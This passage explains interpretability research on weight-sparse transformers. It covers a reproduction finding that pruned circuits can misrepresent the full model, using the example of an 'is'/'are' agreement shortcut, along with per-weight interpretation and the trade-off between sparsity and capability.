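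Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced their main results but found that the circuits could misrepresent the model. Some circuits used parts of the network for different functions than the full model did. Circuits also behaved very differently from the full model on inputs slightly outside the range used for pruning.

The pruning procedure searches for a small set of parts that does the task well, but those parts may not do it the way the full model does. Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" by keeping track of the subject. If the test sentences are short, the nearest noun is nearly always the subject, so a smaller circuit that matches the verb to the nearest noun would pass. After "the keys on the table", that circuit would choose "is", while the full model would correctly choose "are". The circuit would be small and easy to read,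 but it wouldn't explain how the full model works. Drori therefore warns against judging circuits only by their size and performance.

One response is to explain a weight by everything it does rather than by its role in one task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests this approach with an automated system that tries to interpret individual weights across the whole training distribution, because a component can have different functions on different inputs. This makes it harder to mistake a task-specific shortcut for an explanation, but the explanation has to cover far more behaviour.

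Training a model of a given size with sparser weights makes its circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also consider the method too expensive for training frontier models directly.

The trade-off makes it hard to compare sparse and ordinary models. A sparse model might be easier to explain because it organizes the same knowledge better, or because it stores less knowledge. Simple tasks can't distinguish these possibilities because they require few stored facts. A more direct test would be to train a sparse and an ordinary model on the same random facts until both reproduced them equally well, then compare how long an explanation each model needs.
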